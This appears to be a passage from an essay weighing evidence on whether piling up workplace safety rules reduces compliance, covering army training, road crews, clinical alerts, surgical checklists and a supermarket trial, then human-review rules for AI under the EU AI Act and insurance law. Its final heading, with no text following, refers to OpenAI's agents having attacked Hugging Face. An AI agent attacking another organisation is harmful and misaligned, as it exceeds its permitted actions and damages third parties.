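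Soldiers still left things undone. Audacy's *Study says soldiers are overworked* quotes one interviewee as saying, "Nobody does the online training. We click through things." Another said that a single overdue item was treated as "the end of the world", so a leader might as well mark everything green on the status chart. A few recommended refusing requests openly and tactfully, but this was probably less common, since Stars and Stripes attributes the overload partly to leaders' reluctance to push back. A platoon sergeant said he had three computers for 90 people, a problem that more computers would have eased without removing any rule.

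### Willingness as a budget

In 2008, the computer-security researchers Beautement, Sasse and Wonham proposed a more general account of such choices, the *compliance budget*. In their account, a person has a limited willingness to comply, and each demand uses up some of it.

Suppose an accounts clerk will put up with ten minutes of security steps a day before she starts looking for ways round them. Passwords take her three minutes, locking her screen takes two and encrypting files takes four. Her employer then adds a three-minute check on email from outside, which brings the total to 12 minutes. She stops encrypting files, although she had done so for years and the procedure has not changed. She might do this even with an hour to spare that afternoon, because her compliance budget is the amount of effort she will put up with, not the time she has available.

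If the idea is right, the number of rules matters even where time doesn't run out, and adding a rule can cause people to break an older, sound one. The officers who signed more and more forms until a signature meant nothing to them fit this description. But nobody can observe the clerk's budget directly. When she stops encrypting, her willingness may have run out, or she may have always disliked encryption and seen an excuse. Telling the two apart requires counting how many people encrypt their files before and after the email check is added, while the encryption rule stays the same.

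### Watching road workers

Interviews depend on what people choose to disclose, so observation is a useful check. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied the road maintenance division of a large British company. She interviewed managers and supervisors, then accompanied gangs on road repairs, attended safety meetings and talked with workers in the mess rooms.

A sign near the security check at one depot's exit told drivers to wear seat belts. Iszatt-White saw drivers pretend to fasten their belts as they approached the exit, where somebody might check. Fastening a belt takes seconds, so neither lack of time nor the length of the rulebook can explain this.

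The vibration rules are a more serious case. Years of work with drills and saws can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition, so the law limits workers' daily exposure. Workers estimated their exposure at the end of the day instead of recording it as they went, and some carried on past the limit to finish a job. Managers knowingly ignored this. Enforcing the limit would have meant rescheduling the unfinished work or reorganising the gangs.

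One foreman developed white finger while bringing a late tree-clearing contract back on target. He was the only person on the site who could operate a chainsaw. Managers congratulated him on catching up, and nobody asked how many hours he had spent on the saw, although he said the output would have needed "a coach load" of operators. He said he knew the limit and exceeded it to keep his men working. One rule, a target and a shortage of trained staff were enough to leave him without time to do the work within the limit. His own remedy was to press for more trained operators.

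Other violations came from workers' confidence in their own skill. Experienced electricians thought they did not need to work in pairs, and a safety adviser suspected that one man usually sat in the vehicle with a newspaper while the other went up in the basket. Men who worked at height without a harness or guard rail said they had been up there for only a few minutes.

Some rules fitted the work badly. The company required hard hats even for workers who had to run across three lanes of motorway carrying a sign, and a manager thought the hat made the crossing more dangerous. The company later granted exemptions. On the contracts with the fewest accidents, workers brought such problems to safety meetings. At one meeting a steel fixer explained that anti-vibration gloves got stuck in the grip of his tool, and the contract manager agreed to test other combinations straight away. Other workers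 whom Iszatt-White saw drilling without the gloves may have had a similar reason, or may have thought they would never get white finger.

Workers in the study had a recognised right to refuse work, and evidently they sometimes did so openly rather than staying silent. The company's slogan told them not to do a job that wasn't safe, and a member of the human resources staff complained that people now used it to turn down work they didn't want to do.

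A safety officer or supervisor went with Iszatt-White on motorways and major construction sites, and workers apologised for swearing in front of her. They may well have behaved better than usual, in which case she saw fewer violations than normally occur. She also encouraged workers to tell her about rule-breaking, and some may have embellished. Neither doubt applies to the seat-belt mime, because she saw it herself.

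### A railway, a chemical plant and an oil platform

James Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, describes why railway shunters, who couple wagons together, broke a rule. British Rail amended its rule book every six months, and the book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But the shackle that joined two wagons was sometimes too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so shunters could not couple those wagons without breaking the rule. An unacceptable number of shunters died between the buffers each year. Reason adds that people who have to break a rule often find the forbidden way easier and make a habit of it.

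Free's University of Manchester thesis, *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (1994), studied shunters for British Rail because investigators had already linked violations to accidents. Management knew about the violations. A longer shackle might have saved these shunters, but a shorter rule book would not have.

Lawton's 1998 study of shunters, which Iszatt-White summarises, distinguishes four kinds of violation. Some come from poor understanding or inexperience, some from unusual circumstances, some from the wish to keep work moving in bad conditions, and the rest are habitual short cuts. An overgrown rulebook could cause the first kind, because people cannot learn it all, and the third, because they run out of time. But poor training could also cause the first and a broken engine the third, so counting the violations in each category would not show whether the rulebook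 was the cause.

Reason also reports a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Procedure use stood at about 80 per cent for jobs critical to safety or quality, 30 per cent for solving problems and 10 per cent for maintenance. Workers who did not follow the formal procedures gave these reasons, among others:

- the job would not get done if they followed the procedure to the letter
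- they did not know that the procedure existed
- they preferred to rely on their own skill and experience
- they assumed that they already knew what it contained

Only the second reason clearly suggests a rulebook too large to know, and Reason does not report how many people gave it. A fitter who knows a procedure by heart can follow it without opening it, so the low figure for maintenance does not mean that 90 per cent of the work broke the rules. Reason took the results from a personal communication, so readers cannot check the wording of the questions. The survey also gives some evidence of what managers knew, since 51 per cent of them used informal notes on how to do the job, known as "black books", as did 56 per cent of operators.

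Hudson, Verschuur, Parker and colleagues (1998) point out in *Bending the Rules* that oil companies have a strong interest in whether people follow procedures, because a safety management system assumes that they will. Reason describes a test by three of these researchers among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors together accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking between operators: whether they expected to break rules, whether they saw opportunities to work another way, how highly they rated their own skill, and how well the work was planned. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for only 20 per cent. Adding it to the four factors raised the total to just 67 per cent.

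Reason's conclusion that stricter supervision would bring only marginal improvement does not follow. If all 182 operators worked under much the same supervision, supervision could explain little of the difference in their violations, even if removing it would double the number of violations. The 64 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, since people's own estimates of how likely they are to break rules are bound to correlate with breaking them.

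The test also can't settle whether there were too many rules, because operators on one platform share one rulebook, so its length can't explain why some of them broke rules more than others. Reason's profile of the typical violator, a young man with a high opinion of his skills, has a similar limitation. It explains who breaks rules within a workplace, but finding out whether length matters would require comparing workplaces with long and short rulebooks.

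### Too many rules, or the wrong ones

A shorter rulebook would have helped in some of these cases, but others needed a better rule, better equipment or more staff.

| Rule | What people did | What others could see | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online courses for every soldier | One man took the course nine times | Nine certificates | Fewer courses, or more computers |
| Storyboard after each incident | Copied old slides or did not report the incident | Slides, or nothing | Drop the duplicate report |
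| Daily limit on vibration | Exceeded it and estimated the time afterwards | A completed timesheet | More trained operators or a slower programme |
| Electricians work in pairs | One may have sat in the vehicle | Two people on site | Persuade them, or allow solo work where it is safe |
| Seat belts | Mimed fastening them | An apparently belted driver | Enforcement |
| No standing between moving wagons | Stood between them | Coupled wagons | Longer shackles |

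Only the army cases point mainly to the quantity of rules. The army is also the only organisation in the group for which somebody had added up the time the rules required. The other researchers mostly asked why people break a particular rule, and their methods would not easily have revealed that there were too many rules. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* reports interviews and observation with 23 consultant anaesthetists, which traced violations to the nature of the rule, the anaesthetist and the situation. In such a study, a check skipped because eleven others were waiting might be classed under "the situation".

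### Audit, effort and visible danger

Audits affect which rules people skip, but often by teaching them what to fake. The certificate, the timesheet and the gesture at the gate all gave a checker what he was looking for. But when nobody asked a senior army officer for specifics, he inferred that nobody really cared and sent something vague. Wong and Gerras recommend that the army stop asking for a signature on every minor duty and use sampling or audits instead. That could work where an inspector can check the result directly, for example by seeing whether a vehicle starts. It would do less for a counselling session, because the form is the only record of it.

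The effort a rule demands can change from hour to hour. For *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues studied health care, construction and logistics, with an ethnographer spending 25 days in each organisation. Workers asked for help with a heavy object if a colleague was nearby and free, and otherwise lifted it alone. A survey question about whether someone follows the lifting rule would allow only one answer, even from a person who does both in a morning. Hartley and colleagues also say that adapting a rule did not necessarily make the work less safe.

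People are most careful where they can see the danger. Workers at the chemical plant used procedures most for critical jobs, and officers were scrupulous about casualty reports. That should help overloaded staff to keep the most useful checks, but people judge danger poorly where harm is slow. A construction manager told Iszatt-White that men learn to wear goggles because something in the eye hurts at once, whereas a man with a jackhammer doesn't know what it has done to his hearing until he is deaf. When she asked workers about vibration, they said they had done the job for 20 years without any problems, although almost all of them knew someone with white finger.

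## Trials and before-and-after studies: adding and removing rules

Interviews and observation can show which rules people skip, but not what would happen if the organisation added or removed a rule. Studies that measure these effects are scarce, partly because an organisation that has just had an accident wants its new rule everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group.

### One new rule, followed for a year

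Early in 2004 the chief anaesthetist at Percy, a French military teaching hospital, introduced a new rule. Anaesthetists already visited each patient the day before surgery. Now they also had to write in the patient's file which drugs would put the patient to sleep, how to keep the patient asleep and how to keep the airway open, because a different anaesthetist might be on duty for the operation.

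All the staff signed the new protocol, and nobody sent reminders. Two anaesthetists, who kept the study secret from their colleagues, checked the files of 717 patients in four periods of two or three weeks: before the rule, straight after it, six months later and a year later. The required items appeared in the files 62 per cent of the time before the rule and 78 per cent straight after it. The figure was almost as high at six months, but after a year it had fallen almost to its original level.

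Some of the lapses are consistent with anaesthetists rationing limited time. They complied more often for the first operation of the day, usually the most complex, and less often for unscheduled surgery. By the end of the year they also complied less often for Monday operations. The visits for Monday's patients fell on Sunday, when a single anaesthetist had to see all of them and deal with emergencies. One anaesthetist refused to come back on a Sunday for a patient who had arrived late and was not urgent, and the discussion that followed convinced the staff that the rule was not strictly necessary. So selective compliance was partly open here, although the chief never raised the decline at an official briefing.

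Two other reasons had little to do with time, and a shorter rulebook would not have solved either problem. One doctor explained that the file usually arrived with the patient, so nurses who wanted to get ready had to prepare the standard drugs without seeing the plan. Another refused to follow a colleague's plan, saying that doctors must make their own judgements.

The Percy study covered one small department with no comparison group, and the investigators found no adverse event connected with the rule. The results show how long the rule lasted, but not whether patients were worse off when it lapsed. The investigators suggested that a department may do better to forgo a rule that its staff do not see as a priority, and warned that neglect of minor rules can spread to vital ones. This warning matters most for procedural inflation, but they tracked only one rule, so they could not have observed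 neglect spreading.

### More reminders, fewer responses

Computer reminders let researchers count both the instructions and the responses. At a network of health centres in and around New York City, the electronic record prompted a doctor or nurse practitioner when a patient was due for care such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.27 million of these reminders, sent to 112 clinicians between January 2010 and June 2013. The typical clinician accepted about one in five, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

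Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8 per cent of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7 per cent. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and several other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower acceptance rate.

A drop of that size could cancel the benefit of adding a reminder. If acceptance falls by 30 per cent each time, the number of reminders a clinician accepts in a visit with *n* reminders is proportional to

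*n × 0.7ⁿ*

This comes to 0.70 for one reminder, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. The total peaks at about three, close to what the median clinician already received. Beyond that, a new reminder would reduce the number of reminders that clinicians act on, unless it was much more useful than the rest.

That conclusion holds only if the extra reminders cause the fall, and they may not. If a clinician ignores a reminder, it will probably appear again at the patient's next visit, so low acceptance could produce more reminders. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and clinicians with a larger share of repeats accepted fewer. The health centres also kept between 93 and 98 different reminders in use each year, so the clinicians worked under much the same rules, and the number of reminders each received varied mostly with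 their patients and habits.

Some of the results do not fit a simple overload explanation. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, although a yearly count of visits is a poor measure of how rushed each one was. Those who received more alerts about dangerous drug combinations and allergies accepted more of the ordinary reminders, which the researchers had not expected. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, unlike compliance at Percy, possibly because the computer kept prompting clinicians during the visit, whereas the Percy anaesthetists had to remember the rule themselves.

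*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British hospital nurses whose findings agree with the main result. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But the study measured everyone at one time and relied partly on self-reports. Self-reports of fatigue can also understate the effect of alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that useless alerts did not tire them because they had stopped relying on them.

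### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an action plan of more than 100 items. One item required each newly licensed plant to have five full-time engineers to study safety incidents and report to someone outside the chain of command for power production. The group could cost a plant more than half a million dollars a year.

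Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, studied how 13 plants responded, using their technical documents and 80 interviews. He called five plants rule-bound because they did little more than the NRC's standard text required or expected. He called the other eight autonomous because they adapted the idea to their own circumstances or set up something similar before they had to.

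At two of the rule-bound plants, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and indicated with his fingers that he had acted on about a quarter of an inch of it. Two autonomous plants had voluntarily set up almost identical groups of five engineers, so an inspector checking the requirement would have passed all four plants. But staff at the autonomous plants carried out the recommendations promptly.

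In 1982 the rule-bound plants averaged 34 reported events caused by human error, while the autonomous plants averaged 11. From 1981 to 1982, total reported events per plant rose from about 93 to 109 at the rule-bound plants and fell from 49 to 45 at the autonomous ones. Marcus concluded that a bad record leads to rule-bound behaviour, which keeps the record bad, and that autonomy has the opposite effect.

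Marcus's data do not establish that cycle. The rule-bound plants already had almost twice as many events in 1981, and they were about half as old on average, so start-up problems and the stricter reporting requirements on newer plants could explain part of the gap. He adjusted for age, size and finances, but 13 plants are too few to adjust for many factors at once. His estimate of how strongly past events predicted rule-bound behaviour was only about one and a half times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about two. The interviews also took place in 1982, the same year as the errors he was trying to explain, so a plant in trouble may have struck his team as more bureaucratic. Significant events, the kind that may lead the NRC to shut a reactor down, averaged 4.4 at the rule-bound plants and 3.5 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

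Marcus compared ways of carrying out a rule, so his result, even if sound, would not show that plants with fewer rules are safer. It would suggest that regulators learn little about whether rules work by counting how many have been adopted.

### Added rules that saved lives

The best-known evidence for adding a rule comes from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Surgical teams pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients to 0.8 per cent of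 3,955, and complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

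The hospitals' starting points probably explain part of the difference. Before the checklist, only about a third of patients in the eight-city study received all six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, and afterwards more than half did. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate and presumably already took most of these steps. This fits Amalberti's ranking, since he expects a new constraint to help most where an activity is still far from safe.

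The hospitals also adopted the checklist in different ways. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams introduced the list and trained colleagues to use it. Ontario's hospitals had to adopt it. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but staff may often have ticked the boxes without pausing. If so, Ontario resembles the plant with its engineers in the car park. The first study may instead have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, its teams knew that researchers were watching, and hospitals may have been improving anyway.

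Nearly 800 patients died in the first period of the Ontario study, so it would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths like the one in the eight cities. But its margin of error includes a reduction of up to about a fifth, which would be well worth a pause of a few minutes. The two studies are compatible if the checklist helps a great deal in some hospitals and slightly or not at all in others.

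French anaesthesia has a longer record. Grimaud (2006), in *Management of Anaesthetic Risk*, reports that deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 13,000 to one in 145,000 between 1983 and 1999, although doctors were treating sicker patients. He credits the profession's sustained safety work. Since 1994 the law has also required every patient to see an anaesthetist at least two days before planned surgery, which takes far more of a doctor's time than Percy's written plan. Nobody can tell from the national figures how much of the improvement came from such rules and how much from better drugs and monitors, which arrived in the same years. Still, an elevenfold fall alongside heavy new obligations is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding rules generally makes work more dangerous.

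### Supermarkets that dropped their procedures

The most direct test of removing rules took place in 30 Woolworths supermarkets in Queensland, Australia. In her doctoral research at Griffith University, which Dekker supervised, Oberg set out to learn what happens "when you take the rules away". *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) reports the results.

Ten stores carried on as before. Ten others could drop every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require, and their managers decided what to do instead. The last ten could drop the same rules, and their leadership teams also attended three workshops on Dekker's approach to safety and got help managing the change. Stores mainly dropped the company-made parts of the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, team talks and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Of the 20 stores that could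 drop these parts, 19 did.

Oberg compared lost-time injuries, those serious enough to keep someone off work, in the year before the trial and the trial year. They fell significantly in the stores with workshops, but she reports no significant reduction in the stores that only dropped the rules. If dropping the rules had caused the fall, both groups should have improved, so the workshops and support are the more likely explanation.

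Better equipment may have contributed too. Managers in both trial groups said head office now acted faster on their requests, and one store that had identified its box cutters as badly made got to try different knives. One manager asked why it had taken a university trial to get things replaced.

Oberg considers whether researchers' attention could have reduced injuries, and answers that all three groups received the same research visits. But only one group received the workshops, which themselves brought a good deal of attention. She also reports no sign that stores were underreporting injuries, although staff who have just taken ownership of their store's safety record may be reluctant to report them. Each group of stores came largely from its own cluster of suburbs, so local differences could matter. And with two trial groups, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would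 show a "significant" change by luck.

Staff in the trial stores thought their managers did more about safety concerns, and staff in the stores with workshops felt more in control of safety than those in the other two groups. But Oberg surveyed staff only halfway through and at the end, so she can't show that the groups were alike at the start.

The trial could have missed a substantial rise in injuries caused by removing the rules. If, for example, ten stores average 20 lost-time injuries a year, chance alone will put the yearly total between 12 and 29 about 95 per cent of the time. If dropping the checklists raised the expected number to 28, nobody could tell from a single year's total. Rarer disasters, such as a death under a pallet, would almost certainly not show up. The trial is good evidence that stores can drop much of their paperwork for a year without an obvious surge in injuries,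 but weak evidence that doing so is safe.

The company and the supervisor also had something to gain. Woolworths paid for Oberg's scholarship, and Dekker is a leading critic of safety bureaucracy. Even so, Oberg's recommendations are more cautious than her original question. She advised Woolworths to streamline the safety pack, move its legal and administrative parts into an audit that managers already complete, and keep the parts that get staff talking. Some of the comments she collected from stores were requests for more procedure, including one for mats and wet-floor signs in busy areas.

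### Rewriting rules offshore

In 2001 researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology began a programme to improve safety on the vessels that supply oil platforms. Solem and Kongsvik (2013), in *Facilitating cultural change*, report that injuries and collisions with the platforms had been rising and then both fell considerably. Surveys of the crews every two years found that they increasingly trusted the oil company and that safety was given more priority.

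In Norwegian SciTech News' *The last cowboys of the sea* (2004), Thormod Hope, a manager at the oil company Statoil, admitted that communication with the boats had previously been so poor that the company did not know what caused many of the accidents. It had never asked the crews for feedback. Without the crews' knowledge, a company can hardly write rules that fit the work, whether it writes many or few.

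Solem and Kongsvik say it is difficult to attribute the fall in injuries to the programme. An unusually bad run of years is often followed by better ones, even if a programme started in between does nothing. The programme also combined several changes. In slides describing its work with NTNU, Statoil (2015) lists an extra navigator on the bridge of supply vessels, a forum for captains and the correct use of checklists and procedures. An extra navigator is a new requirement that comes with the staff to meet it, so the vessels may have become safer partly because Statoil added rules and people.

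According to *Building a safety focused culture*, by the American oil company ConocoPhillips, a team of skilled offshore workers and leaders in Norway began in 2013 to examine two kinds of dangerous work, lifting by crane and isolating equipment from the process. The requirements were complex and people understood them differently, so the team simplified them. The company links this effort to its Norwegian operation's safest year so far, 2018. But a company that publishes its success is likely to choose its best year, and there is no comparison with platforms that kept the old requirements.

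Neither case separates the effect of shortening a procedure from the effect of improving it. Workers who rewrite a 40-page lifting procedure as ten clear pages also correct mistakes and learn the content.

### The US Army's cuts in 2025

The US Army cut its mandatory training in 2025 (Schogol, 2025, *Did the Army actually listen to soldiers' complaints about mandatory training?*), more than two decades after Wong's panel added up the requirements. No one seems to have published measurements yet of how the cuts affected soldiers' time, false reports or safety.

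The Army could make a before-and-after comparison, because it has unusually good earlier records. Someone could repeat Wong's calculation to see whether the excess of 41 days has gone, and compare company leaders' current working day with RAND's 2019 figure. Shorter days would suggest that the cuts had reduced real work. If the days stayed as long, leaders might have filled the time with something else, or might never have spent it on the courses. Lower commands could also cancel out part of any saving by adding their own courses.

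It would be harder to measure the effect on the harm that a course is meant to prevent. Completion records would not help, because completions must fall when a course becomes optional. For a course on computer security, the Army could send fake phishing messages to soldiers in units that still teach it and in units that have dropped it, then count who clicks. Clicks are frequent enough to show a difference within weeks. No comparable test exists for a course on human trafficking.

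### Ways of managing the rulebook

Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) point out in *Violations and migrations in health care* that most tolerated violations have limited consequences for safety. A list of the rules that supervisors let people break would therefore be an easy place to start looking for rules to delete. The list isn't enough on its own, because the managers of the British road gangs tolerated vibration exposure that was slowly disabling their men.

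| Method | Evidence for it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a new rule that staff do not consider a priority | At Percy, compliance had nearly vanished as a gain within a year | Whether holding back protects the other rules |
| Remove repeats before anything else | Clinicians with more repeated reminders accepted fewer (Ancker and colleagues) | Whether deleting the repeats raises acceptance |
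| Ask the people who do the work to rewrite the rule | Fewer injuries after such efforts offshore and, with workshops, in supermarkets | The rewriting by itself, without extra staff, training or equipment |
| Shorten a checklist instead of abolishing it | Oberg's recommendation | The shorter version, which no store in her trial used |
| Make the safe action the default | General advice from behavioural research | Whether it lets an organisation delete the rule |

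The advice in the last row comes from the Behavioural Insights Team's *EAST for Safety* (2019), which also states that making a procedure clear and simple often significantly increases compliance. One of its examples is smaller packs of pills, which make it slightly harder to get a large number. Changes like this take up nobody's time, because there is no rule to remember.

Organisations that remove rules can easily be misled by averages. Ancker and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after irrelevant ones were removed. Suppose a system shows ten alerts, of which doctors always ignore five and accept the other five 40 per cent of the time. The acceptance rate is 20 per cent. Removing the five ignored alerts doubles it to 40 per cent, even if doctors treat the others exactly as before. The removal still saves the time spent dismissing useless alerts,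 but to show that it improves attention, researchers must measure whether doctors accept more of the alerts that remain.

Hale and Borys's cycle, from the companion to *Working to rule, or working safely?*, is the most complete method, and these studies support parts of it. The Percy investigators carried out the monitoring part of the cycle. A check at six months would have found the rule working well, and only the check at twelve months showed that it had collapsed, so one early audit is not enough. Their interviews then found that the file reached the theatre too late to be useful, which a revision could have fixed. But they didn't revise the rule, so their study can't show whether a revised one would have lasted longer. None of the studies compared a site that used the whole cycle with one that left its rules alone.

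The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies varies the number of rules while keeping their quality the same. Woolworths removed the rules that the law did not require, which may well have been the least useful. The clinicians with more reminders had different patients, and the nuclear plants differed in how they applied a rule. Changes in compliance could therefore have come from the number of rules, the kind of rules, the people or the support they received.

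An experiment could separate the effect of a rulebook's length from the effect of its rules' quality. A company with 40 similar depots might collect 60 similar minor rules, each taking about a minute a shift, and give some depots a random 10 of them, others a random 30, and the rest all 60. Random selection would keep the average quality of the rules equal. Every depot would also follow the same five vital rules, and observers would record how often workers obeyed them. If compliance with those five fell as the list grew, the length of the list would be the cause. The company would not have to wait for accidents to get results, because workers get thousands of chances a month to obey or skip a strap check.

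## Laws and company policies: human review added to AI

Human-review requirements for AI are recent, and the people who wrote them often explained their reasons, so documents can show whether incidents prompted the requirements and whether anyone has since withdrawn them. If AI is following the pattern of other safety rules, we would expect lawmakers and companies to have responded to incidents mostly by adding human checks, and several checks to apply to the same decision by now.

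### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I covers AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

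Neither article generally requires a person to check every output. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy, and Article 26 lets organisations decide how to organise their own staff. An employer might well comply if its overseer checks one decision in 50 and can halt the system. A cautious legal department might instead require sign-off on every decision, and much of the extra work would then come from the employer's reading of the law.

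The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's reason, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and the same passage suggests that recording both confirmations in the system's logs could be enough. Those logs would not show how long each person had spent comparing the faces.

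The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are probably among the main users of this technology, so the Act's strictest check may not apply where matches are most common.

Even so, several human decisions can apply to a single police search. If detectives want to search recorded station footage for a convicted fugitive, a judge or an administrative authority must authorise the search, in advance or within 48 hours. Two people must confirm any match, unless the law exempts the police. Officers may not base a decision that harms the person legally on the match alone, so somebody has to weigh other evidence. The police must also document each use in the case file and report on their use of such systems every year. The human decisions settle different questions,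 namely whether the search is justified, whether the face is the right one and whether there is enough other evidence.

The Act's oversight rules were not a response to any particular accident. The Commission's expert group listed human oversight among the requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

### Postponed before they began

Nobody has yet had to comply with Articles 14 and 26. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier (Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, a delay of one year.

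The Omnibus changed the date of the oversight duties but kept them. Lawmakers also tried to prevent duplication. In the preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, they ask authorities to ensure that their supervision of sectoral and national laws does not create overlaps. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the change for machinery, which would have fallen under both the AI Act and a separate machinery law. Lawmakers took machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. Manufacturers should have fewer laws to consult, but their machines will still need human oversight.

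This makes the Omnibus a much smaller relaxation than the 2013 cut to England's child-protection guidance. It does show that lawmakers can notice overlapping rules before an accident forces them to. If they postpone the duties again, the delay will start to look more like a removal.

### Old checks restated for AI

New rules on AI for American health insurers largely repeat older ones. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must decide. California already reserved such denials for licensed professionals, so the Act added little work for insurers that had been obeying the law. The legislature passed it after lawsuits had accused insurers of using algorithms to refuse care. An incident may thus have led to a new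 law that added few new duties, much as the American hospital re-emphasised its existing sponge policy.

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run to provide public Medicare cover, must follow a similar federal rule. A doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Federal regulators tightened the wording on expertise in 2023, but the review requirement is older. Federal law generally displaces state law for these plans, so an insurer would seldom have to carry out both the state and federal reviews for the same patient.

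Both rules apply only when the answer is unfavourable. If a plan refuses five requests in 100, its professionals must examine those five, and software may approve the other 95. This takes much less work than reviewing every output, and reviewers spend their time on cases where a mistake would leave a patient without care. The rules don't protect a patient when software wrongly approves a harmful treatment, but the doctor who requested the treatment has at least considered it.

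### One refused loan

Human checks are more likely to accumulate where separate lawmakers deal with privacy, consumer credit and AI. Suppose Marta, who lives in an EU country, applies to a bank for €8,000 to buy a car. The bank's AI system rates her a poor risk, partly because of a credit agency's score, and the bank refuses the loan. Up to six human checks could apply to her case.

| Check | When it applies | What the person decides |
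|---|---|---|
| Oversight under the AI Act | From December 2027, for the system as a whole | Whether the system works properly, and whether to override it |
| Loan officer confirms the refusal | If the bank's own policy requires it | Whether to refuse Marta |
| Review under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR | At Marta's request, if the refusal was fully automated | Whether the refusal stands |
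| Review under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive | At Marta's request, if automated processing played a part; from 20 November 2026 | Whether the refusal stands |
| Review at the credit agency | At Marta's request, if the bank relied heavily on the agency's score | Whether the score is right |
| Complaint to the bank, then to an ombudsman or court | If Marta complains | Whether the bank treated her properly |

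The two reviews in the middle of the table duplicate each other. Each lets Marta give her side and ask a person to reconsider the same refusal, so one competent employee with the power to reverse it should be able to satisfy both laws. The bank's own complaint process will often re-examine the refusal too. The loan officer also decides the same question earlier. If the officer actually weighs each case, the refusal is no longer fully automated and the GDPR review may no longer apply. The credit directive's review still applies, because automated processing played a part.

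The other checks each add something. The overseer might notice that the system refuses too many applicants from one district, which no review of Marta's file would reveal. The agency can correct a record that includes the debt of somebody with the same name, an error the bank may not know about. A court is independent of the bank.

The AI Act avoids some repetition. Under Article 26, a bank that follows the financial sector's rules on internal governance counts as having met the duty to monitor the system. The bank must also tell Marta that it uses the system. Where data-protection law requires an impact assessment, the bank must use the information that comes with the system to carry it out. These duties also take staff time, but they don't lead anyone to reconsider her refusal.

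Duplicate reviews may not take up most of the staff time. If the bank refuses 1,000 people a month and an officer spends ten minutes checking each refusal, the checks take 167 hours. If 50 of those people ask for a review and each review takes 40 minutes, that adds 33 hours, or 67 if separate teams carry out the GDPR and credit reviews. Merging the two reviews would save 33 of 233 hours, or 14 per cent. Most of the time goes on the officer's checks, which the bank's policy requires, so removing the duplicate legal rights would not affect them.

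Incidents explain little of this buildup of review requirements. The GDPR's rule comes from a 1995 directive that already limited purely automated decisions. Marta faces several overlapping checks mainly because different laws protect her as a data subject, a borrower and a person affected by AI. Dekker likewise traces much of the growth in safety paperwork to causes other than accidents.

### What OpenAI changed after its agents attacked Hugging Face

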